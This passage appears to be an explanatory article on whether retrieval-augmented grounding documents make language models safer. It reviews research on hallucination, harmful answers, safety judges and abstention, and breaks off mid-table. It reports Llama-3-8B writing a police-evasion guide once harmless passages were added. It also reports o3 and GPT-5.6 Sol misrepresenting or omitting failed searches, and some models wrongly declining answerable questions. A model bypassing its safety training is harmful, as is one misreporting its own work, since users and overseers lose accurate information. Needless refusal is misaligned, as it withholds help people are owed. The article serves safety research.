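# Grounding documents as an unintended safety layer in deployed language models

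## What grounding documents are and how they could make a model safer

A large language model is a program that writes text after learning patterns from an enormous body of writing. If a user types only a question, the model can draw only on what it retained from that training. Many companies want an assistant that answers from their own manuals, a legal database or today's search results, so their software puts those texts into the prompt, the input that the model reads before it replies. Texts added for this purpose are called grounding documents.

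Companies use grounding documents to get correct and current answers. The documents may also prevent dangerous answers, but An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found little evidence either way when they took up the question in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. The question matters in practice because developers edit, replace and delete documents for ordinary business reasons, and an employee who updates a refund policy does not expect to alter a safeguard.

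### From question to answer

The usual way to choose the documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents that match a question and gives the model both. For example, a customer might ask the assistant on an airline's website whether they will get a refund if they cancel tomorrow's flight.

The airline has already cut its policy pages into short passages and stored them in a searchable index. When a customer asks a question, a program called the retriever scores the passages against it. Some retrievers count the words that the question and passage share. Others turn each text into a list of numbers and look for passages whose numbers are close to the question's, so that "money back" can match "refund". The retriever keeps the few passages that score highest, and in Amazon's RAG service the default is up to five, according to AWS's *Configure and customize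 queries for managed knowledge bases*. Here the top passages might cover refunds by fare type, the deadline for cancelling and, less usefully, baggage fees. The software pastes them into a template with an instruction and the customer's question. The model reads all of it and replies that the flexible fare is refundable until departure and the basic fare is not.

An and colleagues write the procedure as a formula:

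r = G(i + D + q)

G is the model, i the instruction, D the documents, q the question and r the response. The plus signs mean only that the template joins the texts into one input. Without documents the formula becomes

r = G(i′ + q)

where i′ is a different instruction, since it makes no sense to point a model to documents that are not there.

A documents-only instruction is a prompt telling the model to answer only from the supplied documents. An and colleagues used the wording "You should only use the following documents." The default prompt in *Managed RAG with Custom Prompting*, an AWS tutorial for customers, similarly restricts the model to the search results and tells it to admit when they contain no answer. *Reduce hallucinations*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, lists the same restriction among its advanced techniques.

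Replacing the documents a model retrieves can change most of its answers, even without retraining. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) connected a small model to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and trained the two to work together. They then asked the system, without retraining it between runs, who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With the 2016 edition of Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 office-holders correctly, and with the 2018 edition it named 68% of the 2018 ones. When the edition and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% in one direction and 4% in the other.

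However, the system could still answer from memory. On a standard set of factual questions, it answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. This is useful for a geography question, but less desirable when the developer was relying on the documents to limit what the assistant will discuss.

### False answers and harmful answers

An assistant can fail its users by hallucinating, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned such a statement. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to an Air Canada web page that ruled out claims after travel.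 The tribunal held the airline responsible for both the chatbot's answer and the web page, and ordered it to pay $812.02. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was running, so the case is not evidence for or against RAG, but a policy page in the prompt ought to prevent this sort of error.

A harmful answer is a different failure from an inaccurate one. It helps someone hurt a person, commit a crime or break a rule set by the model's developer, and it may be true. Instructions for malicious software, for example, are harmful because they work. This complicates the hope that one remedy will fix both failures, because anything that makes answers more accurate will also make harmful answers more effective when the model is willing to give them.

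Reducing hallucination was one of the reasons Lewis and colleagues gave for developing RAG. When people compared 452 pairs of generated quiz clues, they judged the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of cases and the version without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. A year later, in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) tested retrieval as a remedy for made-up facts in chatbots and reported that it cut hallucinated responses by over 60%.

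Lewis and colleagues did not design their system to prevent harmful answers. In a closing statement on social impact, they acknowledged that people might use it, like any language model, to produce abuse, spam or fake news, though "arguably to a lesser extent". Their experiments covered question answering, quiz clues and fact checking, so they had not measured this. The idea still spread, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, describe it as conventional wisdom that a model with trusted documents should be safer than one without, unless an attacker has tampered with the collection. An and colleagues had already found that harmless documents can raise the number of harmful answers.

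### How documents could protect

The simplest way a grounding document could make a model safer is by supplying the right answer. A model with the refund rules in its prompt has less need to guess at them. This could help with hallucination but does little for harmful questions, where the problem is rarely a missing fact.

Documents can also limit the subjects a model covers. If an airline gives a model only passages about fares and baggage and instructs it to use nothing else, a request for help with fraud falls outside the model's job, and the passages contain no answer to it. Any such protection depends on what the documents happen to leave out, and it lasts only as long as the model keeps to them.

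A model given grounding documents can also reply that they do not contain the answer. Amazon's default prompt instructs the model to do this, and Anthropic advises developers to give Claude explicit permission to admit that it does not know. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a stronger cue on search agents, which are models that decide for themselves when to search. When a search failed, the search tool reported the failure and explained why. Three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, then declined unanswerable questions 243% more often and gave 84% fewer hallucinated answers, without doing worse on answerable questions. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead, and needed the cue to be in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. A cue that works on one model may therefore not work on its successor if it stays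 in the same place.

### How documents could expose

Grounding documents might weaken safety training, the stage of development in which a model learns to decline harmful requests. Developers show the model many such requests, each with a suitable reply. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), each reply must open with a short refusal and then give at least two sentences of reasons. A typical training example is therefore brief, with a bare request followed by an apology and an explanation. A RAG prompt looks quite different because it contains pages of reference text and an instruction to use it.

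One danger is that the documents may contain the harmful answer, even if they come from an ordinary source. An and colleagues noticed that encyclopedia articles about famous historical malware could help a model fulfill a request to write malware. A company's maintenance manuals or chemical safety sheets could pose the same problem.

The less obvious danger is that documents can change the model's task. When a harmful question comes with five passages and an instruction to base the answer on them, the model may treat it as a summarising task and skip the decision about whether to answer. In an example from An and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, refused to write a guide to escaping the police in a car chase when it had no documents. When the researchers added five harmless passages, including a history of police pursuits and an account of a Second World War fighter plane,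 it wrote the guide. Most of the advice appeared nowhere in the passages, so the model had supplied it from memory despite being told to use only the documents. The one point it took from them was about tracking devices that police use to follow fleeing cars, which it turned into a tip for fugitives.

An and colleagues suspect that relevant passages lead the model to treat the topic as acceptable, and that safety training carries over poorly to a summarising task it never covered. They call for research on the mechanism. The example does show that a safe model given safe documents can still produce an unsafe answer.

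### Incidental protection

With effects pulling both ways, only a measurement can settle which is larger for a given assistant. Incidental protection is the rate of bad answers without documents minus the rate with them, on the same questions:

incidental protection = (bad-answer rate without documents) − (bad-answer rate with documents)

Suppose the airline tries 200 harmful questions on its assistant. With no documents in the prompt, the model gives 24 harmful answers, a rate of 12%. With the policy passages, it gives 10, or 5%, so the incidental protection is 7 percentage points. If another model goes from 3% to 9% on the same test, the figure is −6, which means the documents make that model less safe. (These numbers are invented.) The same subtraction works for hallucinations on harmless questions, and one assistant can have a positive figure for hallucinations and a negative one for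 harm.

Using the same questions makes the comparison fair and also makes it possible to see whether the documents caused any unsafe answers. The drop from 24 unsafe answers to 10 might mean that the documents prevented 14 and caused none, or that they prevented 18 and caused 4. A developer would want to know about those 4, and only a question-by-question comparison can reveal them.

The figure has two weaknesses. First, it mixes the effect of the documents with the effect of the instruction, because the instruction changes from i to i′ when the documents are removed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser, for instance, told their models to rely on their own knowledge in one condition and on the supplied documents in the others. Comparing several sets of documents under a single instruction avoids this problem. Second, an assistant that refused every question whenever its prompt contained documents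 would be useless, yet it would get the highest figure its no-documents rate allows. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how often the assistant answers harmless questions correctly when it has its documents.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Studies of this kind produce too many thousands of answers for people to read, so researchers use a safety judge, a model that labels answers as safe or unsafe. The judge typically receives the question, the answer and a list of forbidden categories, and returns a one-word verdict. Some companies run the same sort of model as a filter in live products, where it is called a guardrail.

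Judges disagree considerably about which answers are harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three judges on the same answers and measured agreement between each pair with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pairs scored 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47. On questions about fraud, WildGuard flagged 16.2% of answers and ShieldGemma flagged 0.2%. The overall trends held whichever judge they used. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) adds that judges can misjudge an answer that opens with a refusal and then helps anyway, and that rewording the judge's prompt can by itself change the harmful-answer rate.

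LLM judges also adjust poorly to the setting. An and colleagues point out that an assistant built on a collection of statutes might properly answer legal questions that a general policy would forbid. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most judges become considerably less accurate when the prompt gives them an altered definition of what is safe.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most troublesome result for incidental protection. The study kept each answer fixed and changed only the judge's input, adding harmless retrieved passages to the question. The verdict on the answer flipped in about 8% of cases. In a hand-checked sample of 150 flips, 64% went from right to wrong, often because the judge missed harm it had caught before. A study that gave its judge the documents in only one condition could therefore report several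 points of protection that came entirely from the judge. An and colleagues avoided this problem by always giving their judge only the question and the answer.

### Unwilling or unable

A model can decline a harmful question because the request is harmful, which is a safety refusal, or because the documents do not contain the answer, which is a missing-information refusal. (Declining a harmless factual question for lack of evidence is usually called abstention.) A judge will normally rate either kind of refusal as safe, so even a reliable verdict of "safe" does not show which kind occurred.

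Indira Saravanan and Fraser quote two replies from Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, to a question about how a particular text describes causing fatal car crashes. With no documents in the prompt, the model declined, citing the danger of the subject, and pointed to sources of help. With a few unrelated articles in the prompt, it apologised and replied that the documents were about gardening. Both replies were harmless, but the second doesn't show what the model would have done if the prompt had included the text. Some replies give both reasons, and sorting refusals by reason is imperfect. The model the researchers used to classify them matched human readers about 85% of the time.

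A model can also seem cautious because it fails to find relevant information in its documents. In An and colleagues' study, Google's Gemma-7B seemed unusually safe with documents in its prompt. The researchers then gave each model 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages. Gemma-7B declined 22.2% of them, usually after wrongly concluding that the passages had nothing relevant, while no other model declined more than 4.7%. The same failure explained much of Gemma-7B's good record on harmful questions.

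Refusals of harmful requests and refusals for lack of knowledge also overlap inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied six models of seven to nine billion parameters. For each kind of refusal, they measured how a model's internal state differed between prompts it should refuse and near-identical prompts it should answer. The two differences pointed in much the same direction, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical. Signals specific to each kind emerged mainly in the later stages of processing. The unanswerable questions concerned things such as invented people, so the finding bears only indirectly on gaps in a set of documents, but it is consistent with how similar the two kinds of refusal look in the model's replies.

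Indira Saravanan and Fraser test this more directly by putting a document containing the harmful answer into the prompt and asking again. Lack of information can no longer explain a refusal, so a model that still declines is much more likely to be unwilling, while one that now answers had been declining because it lacked the information.

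## Products with retrieval switched on and off

Outsiders can rarely measure incidental protection in a commercial product, because a company that sells answers from a legal database has no reason to offer a version without the database. As a substitute, researchers at Stanford and Yale compared commercial legal tools with a general model that answered without retrieval.

### Legal research tools in 2024

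In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. By early 2024 the two dominant legal publishers in the United States were selling assistants that answered from the publishers' own collections, and both promoted RAG as the remedy for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claimed that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found no clear evidence for these claims and tested them in *Hallucination-Free?*.

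The researchers chose three products. Lexis+ AI searches the LexisNexis collection of cases, statutes and commentary, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research searches a similar range of material. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, has a much smaller library of practice guides written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 without documents and instructed it to answer precisely, cite cases and avoid hedging.

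The test had 202 questions. Eighty were general legal research, including bar exam questions, and 70 depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not later pick the ones the tools answered badly. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. When another reader regraded a sample of 48, the two sets of grades agreed 85.4% of the time.

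Magesh and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted refusals and uncited correct answers as incomplete, and only correct answers with sound citations as accurate.

This definition is stricter than the one behind LexisNexis's advertising, which requires only that a link lead to a real document. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that a different judge had decided. The link worked, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would have been badly misled.

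| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

(The last column is arithmetic from the others.)

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. However, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was low largely because it seldom gave a full answer, which Magesh and colleagues attribute to its small library. This gives lawyers some protection, but they have to find the missing answers elsewhere. Only Lexis+ AI combined a low hallucination rate with a full answer to most questions.

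Each product displays the documents it has retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answer and work out what had probably gone wrong. Many errors had more than one cause. Poor retrieval was the most common cause for Lexis+ AI, contributing to 47% of its hallucinations. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for example, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Sources that did not apply, because they came from the wrong jurisdiction or had been overruled, contributed to 38%.

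Westlaw's tool, by contrast, often retrieved useful documents and then misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. In one case it reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in a video game, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the game's owner. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, so each had more room for mistakes.

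In the plainest failure, Ask Practical Law AI answered that courts review abortion restrictions under the "undue burden" standard, which the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed that reversal, and one mentioned it in the title. Better documents would not have helped, since the articles already contained the right answer.

The tools were better at resisting mistaken users. Agreeing with a false premise contributed to at most 6% of any tool's hallucinations, and Lexis+ AI sometimes corrected the premise and cited the current law.

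These results can't be used to calculate incidental protection, because GPT-4 differed from the products in more than its lack of documents. Westlaw's tool appears to use GPT-4, but LexisNexis has published little about how its own tool works, and that tool puts each question through several additional checks. GPT-4 was also told not to hedge, which may have led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and did not present their rates as typical of everyday use. LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool by the time they published. The study is therefore a poor guide to today's error rates, but it is still good evidence that an excellent database doesn't prevent false answers.

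### The same model with and without web search

General assistants allow a fairer test because a developer can switch web search on or off without changing the model. Switching search on only makes it available. OpenAI tells developers that the model can answer with or without searching, so results with search on may include some answers that used no retrieved text.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding comparison. It contains 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with most of the legal questions taken from the Stanford study. After each opening question, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-ups. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims, whether or not search is available.

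To keep costs down, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each field except programming. They took up to five claims from every answer, for at most 1,500 per field. An automated judge then looked up the sources, including the full text of PDFs. A claim counted as hallucinated if the judge could not confirm the reference or the source did not support the claim. On a sample of more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with human readers about the reference 97.0% of the time and about the content 87.9% of the time. For programming, the judge assessed 600 whole answers and marked any that used a package, function or installation command that does not exist.

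Two models went through the test both ways, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.5, averaged over the four fields, the calculation is:

incidental protection = 60.0% − 30.2% = 29.8 percentage points

Web search removed about half of the model's hallucinations. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reduction was 15.6 points. The results varied widely between fields.

| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off | Search on | Protection | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Search on | Protection |
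|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | −2.1 | 44.8% | 33.0% | 11.8 |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 22.7 | 84.0% | 29.6% | 54.4 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 25.2 | 85.6% | 29.2% | 56.4 |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 16.4 | 25.7% | 29.0% | −3.3 |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 15.6 | 60.0% | 30.2% | 29.8 |

The two negative figures are small enough to be chance. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate on the legal questions ranged from 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting to 46.4% with reasoning switched off, a much bigger difference than search made. The negative figures are therefore not good evidence that search made the answers worse, but a developer could not assume that it made them better either. One possible reason search did not clearly help is that both models made fewer errors in law and programming to begin with, so it had less to correct.

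Search eliminated a larger share of bad references than of unsupported claims. On the research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the rate of claims that the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues note that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. They also found that Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often and GPT cited research papers more often, so some of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that were easier to read. As in the lawyers' problem from 2024, a real citation could still lead to a document that did not support the answer.

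Part of the 29.8-point difference comes from how the test works. A model without search has to cite sources from memory, and a true statement with a misremembered source counts as a hallucination. A user who wanted only the fact would probably be less affected by turning search off. The comparison is exact only for the opening questions, because each follow-up depends on the model's previous answer.

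Switching retrieval on or off can matter much less on easier questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, covers three sets of prompts that ask for long factual answers. Two are from LongFact, one about concepts and the other about specific things such as people and places. The third, FActScore, asks for biographies of notable people. Two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show the share of claims that were wrong.

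| Prompts | GPT-5 Thinking, search off | Search on | o3, search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, specific things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

On the biographies, search cut errors by 2.7 points for GPT-5 Thinking and by 18.5 points for o3, an older OpenAI model. In both cases it removed about three quarters of the errors. The drop was larger for o3 almost entirely because o3 made more errors without search. Developers who replace an old model with a better one may therefore find that their documents prevent fewer errors, even though retrieval works as well as before. OpenAI used o3 with web access as the grader throughout, so o3 also graded its own answers.

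The figure depends just as heavily on the questions. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers, OpenAI found that GPT-5 Thinking gave a wrong answer 40% of the time without search. Fan and colleagues measured the model's accuracy with search at 95.1%, so at most 4.9% of its answers were wrong. That implies at least 35 points of protection, though this is an approximation because the two results come from separate tests. The same model therefore gained less than 3 points on biographies of well-known people and more than 30 on obscure facts. A company whose manuals contain details that appear nowhere else is probably closer to the second case.

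Results may differ again in real conversations. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims on ordinary ChatGPT traffic contained an error, several times its rate on the three sets of prompts above. The published comparison covers only answers with browsing available, so it doesn't show how the model would have done without search.

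Newer models have fewer paired results with and without search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report hallucinations in conversations where users had complained of factual errors, but neither separates answers with search from answers without it. HalluHard has no such pair for Google's Gemini because the judge could not open the links that Google's search service returned. It also has none for the open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai because their developers' own interfaces did not include search.

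The best available comparisons of the same model with and without search cover models from 2025. Those models were already becoming more accurate without search. In HalluHard, the average hallucination rate without search fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The comparisons measure only accuracy, so harmful answers by assistants with search need separate tests.

### When the documents go missing

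A live product can lose its grounding documents unintentionally, most simply because of a setting. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but OpenAI notes that many requests through its API, which other companies use to build on its models, do not use browsing. A developer has to add the search tool to the request. A developer who likes a model's answers in ChatGPT and then builds a product on the same model without search will get the results in the "search off" columns.

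Even with search switched on, the model may not use it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* discusses a ChatGPT answer published in Wired. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, entered the same prompt on 5 January and got an inconsistent result. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model so quickly, so the article suggests that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search. A user could therefore get an answer from the web one day and from memory the next without changing anything.

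A search tool or index can also break. OpenAI simulated this for its GPT-5 system card by disabling the browsing tool or making it return error codes, and measured how often the model misrepresented what it had done. The older o3 gave a deceptive answer in 61% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 11%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish, so the improvement shows that developers can reduce this behaviour by training against it, but a model without such training may still misreport a failed search.

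For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gave models a task that would normally require search, made the search tool unavailable and counted how often the final message failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions it uses in its own products to prevent such omissions, so the result is most relevant to companies that build on these models and write their own instructions.

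The GPT-5.6 card suggests how the omission may happen. In some of the cases OpenAI reviewed, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised in its reasoning that its tools were unavailable but treated the failure as temporary. Its final answer could then present unchecked work as finished, without telling the user that the tools had failed.

Sometimes the search runs normally but returns nothing. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that the model in a basic RAG system cannot then pause to request the missing information. If the airline's retriever found no passages about cancelled flights, the template would contain an instruction to use the documents and the customer's question, but no documents. The model might decline to answer, or it might give an answer from memory that looks just like a grounded one.

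Individual users have reported similar failures. In *GPT 5 frequently fails to use search results in the Assistant*, a customer of the search company Kagi wrote that GPT-5 seemed to receive blank results more than half the time. In *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a post dated July 2026, a ChatGPT subscriber described the model trying to fetch web pages from a part of the system with no internet connection. The subscriber asked OpenAI to make ChatGPT state when web search is unavailable and to stop it from drawing conclusions that appear to rest on pages it never retrieved. Each report comes from one person, so neither shows how common the problem is.

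No well-documented public case shows a deployed assistant giving worse answers because it lost its documents. This is weak reassurance, because such a failure would be hard to notice from outside. The user cannot see the prompt, and a fluent answer from memory gives no sign that the documents are missing. A displayed list of retrieved documents, like the one in the three legal tools, at least lets the user see when nothing was retrieved.

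Even that list can be incomplete. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool repeated points from overruled cases without citing the cases, and suspected that the software was suppressing citations to cases Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad sources out of the answer left the error in and removed the citation that could have alerted readers to it.

Developers, unlike their customers, can log how many passages each question retrieves and, before launch, run their test questions once with the document space left empty. The test run would show whether the assistant reports that it has nothing to work from, and would supply the no-documents rate needed to calculate incidental protection.

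## Factual questions whose documents do not contain the answer

An empty document space is easy to detect, but a retriever can also return passages on the right subject that do not answer the question. For example, when a customer asks the airline's assistant about bereavement fares, the retriever might return only passages on refunds for cancelled flights and lost baggage.

### What counts as enough

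In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguished documents that answer a question from documents that are only related to it. By their definition, a question has sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the documents. "Plausible" means only that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace, so the answer may be wrong. A developer can therefore judge sufficiency on live questions, before anyone knows the right answer.

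*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of the study by two of its authors, gives the example of a question about which laboratory housed room 404, the supposed source of the "page not found" error code. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page is highly relevant but insufficient. To be sufficient, documents must also settle any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali's train to Marseille shows that it is France.

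The researchers labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and documents by hand, then looked for a model that could do the same job. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time. A check for the known correct answer in the documents matched them 80.9% of the time.

They then used Gemini to label three larger datasets. FreshQA supplied 452 questions about facts that can change, with documents from hand-picked web pages. HotpotQA and Musique supplied 500 questions each, many of which require combining several facts. The documents were sufficient for 77.4% of FreshQA questions, but only about 44% of HotpotQA questions and 45% of Musique questions. Insufficient documents are therefore common even in tests that researchers built to be answerable.

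### Results with and without sufficient context

The hand-labelled set gives the clearest breakdown, with 63 questions that had sufficient context and 52 that did not. All the models date from 2024.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Hallucinated | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
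| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the documents were insufficient, every model abstained on at least half of the questions, but hallucinations were still common. Claude hallucinated least when the documents were sufficient and second most when they were not, so a model's hallucination rate on answerable questions is a poor guide to its rate on unanswerable ones. The insufficient group had only 52 questions, so differences of a few points between models are not meaningful.

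On the three larger datasets, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered between a third and three fifths of the questions correctly even when the documents were insufficient. The models could answer some of these questions without any documents. Others had only two possible answers, or needed one fact from the documents and others that the model had learned in training. A rule that forced the model to abstain whenever the documents were insufficient would prevent these correct answers.

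Researchers disagree about whether a model should answer from memory when its documents don't contain the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), for instance, counts abstention as the only correct response in that case. That suits an airline that doesn't want its model to state policies from memory, but it would be a poor rule for a general assistant.

### Fewer abstentions with documents

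Joren and colleagues also ran the models without documents, and found that adding documents raised accuracy but made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

A fall in abstention is harmful when wrong answers replace the abstentions, but a model that has just received the answer should stop declining. The study does not directly report how often wrong answers replaced abstentions for Claude and Gemini, but this can be reconstructed from its other figures. With documents, Claude answered at least half of each large dataset correctly, so its 52% abstention rate cannot apply to any of those datasets as a whole. The rate does fit the 102 FreshQA questions with insufficient context, where 53 abstentions would give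 52.0%.

On those questions Claude was right 33.3% of the time, so about 15% of its responses were wrong. Without documents it answered only 15.9% of questions, so most of the questions it stopped declining probably got correct answers. Gemini did much worse if its 18.6% abstention rate covers the same 102 questions. It was right on 41.2% of them, which would leave about 40% wrong. Without documents it declined every FreshQA question and so made no errors, which would put its incidental protection on these questions at about −40 percentage points.

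Gemma shows the danger of insufficient documents most clearly. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no documents and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. The second figure covers only the questions whose documents were insufficient. Those questions may be harder, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

### Do documents make models overconfident?

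Joren and colleagues suggest that having any documents at all may make a model more confident and so more willing to answer. They did not test this, but later studies have measured parts of it.

*NOVA* (2026) found that models stated higher confidence, on average, when unhelpful passages were added to the correct one, even completely irrelevant passages. This supports the idea, but the correct passage was always present, so the experiment doesn't cover documents that lack the answer.

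Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, 2025) tested questions whose documents lacked the answer, mainly on Llama and Qwen models of about seven billion parameters. They asked each question 16 times and treated agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. They compared confidence with accuracy using the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect. On one set of English questions, the score was 0.127 without documents and worsened to 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages. Replacing one of the ten with a useful passage improved it to 0.026.

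When given only irrelevant passages, the models were strongly overconfident in the answers they gave, but they also refused more of the questions they could answer correctly without documents. If documents simply raised confidence, refusals should have fallen. Part of the overconfidence came from a drop in accuracy, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same.

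The content of the documents seems to matter more than their presence. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave search agents questions that no document could settle, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. When all the relevant evidence from the searches suggested that a question was unanswerable, six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. When it all seemed to support an answer, they abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. These rates come from different sets of questions, so some questions may have been easier to recognise as unanswerable, but the difference is very large.

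Such warnings are rare because people seldom write about what nobody knows. They made up 13% to 22% of what the agents retrieved for unanswerable questions.

Xie and colleagues also found a smaller fall in abstention. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only slightly, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

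### The opposite result in newer models

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), the largest recent test, found that documents make models abstain far more often. It tested 27 models on the video game *Minecraft*, whose developers keep adding new items. Where possible, the researchers ran each model with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, which gave 40 versions in total. They built a searchable collection from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, and wrote 700 questions that this collection could answer and 300 about features that first appeared on the wiki later.

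One question asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, and the correct answer is 4. The retriever found pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour but none on copper, which was added only in July 2025. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer and listed the four materials it covered. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points.

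Thakur and colleagues count only the first kind of reply as a correct abstention, because old documents cannot prove that an item does not exist. The table shows how often models abstained correctly with no documents, after one search, and when they could request up to two more rounds of searching.

| Model | No documents | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
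| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning off | 2.3% | 36.0% | 19.7% |
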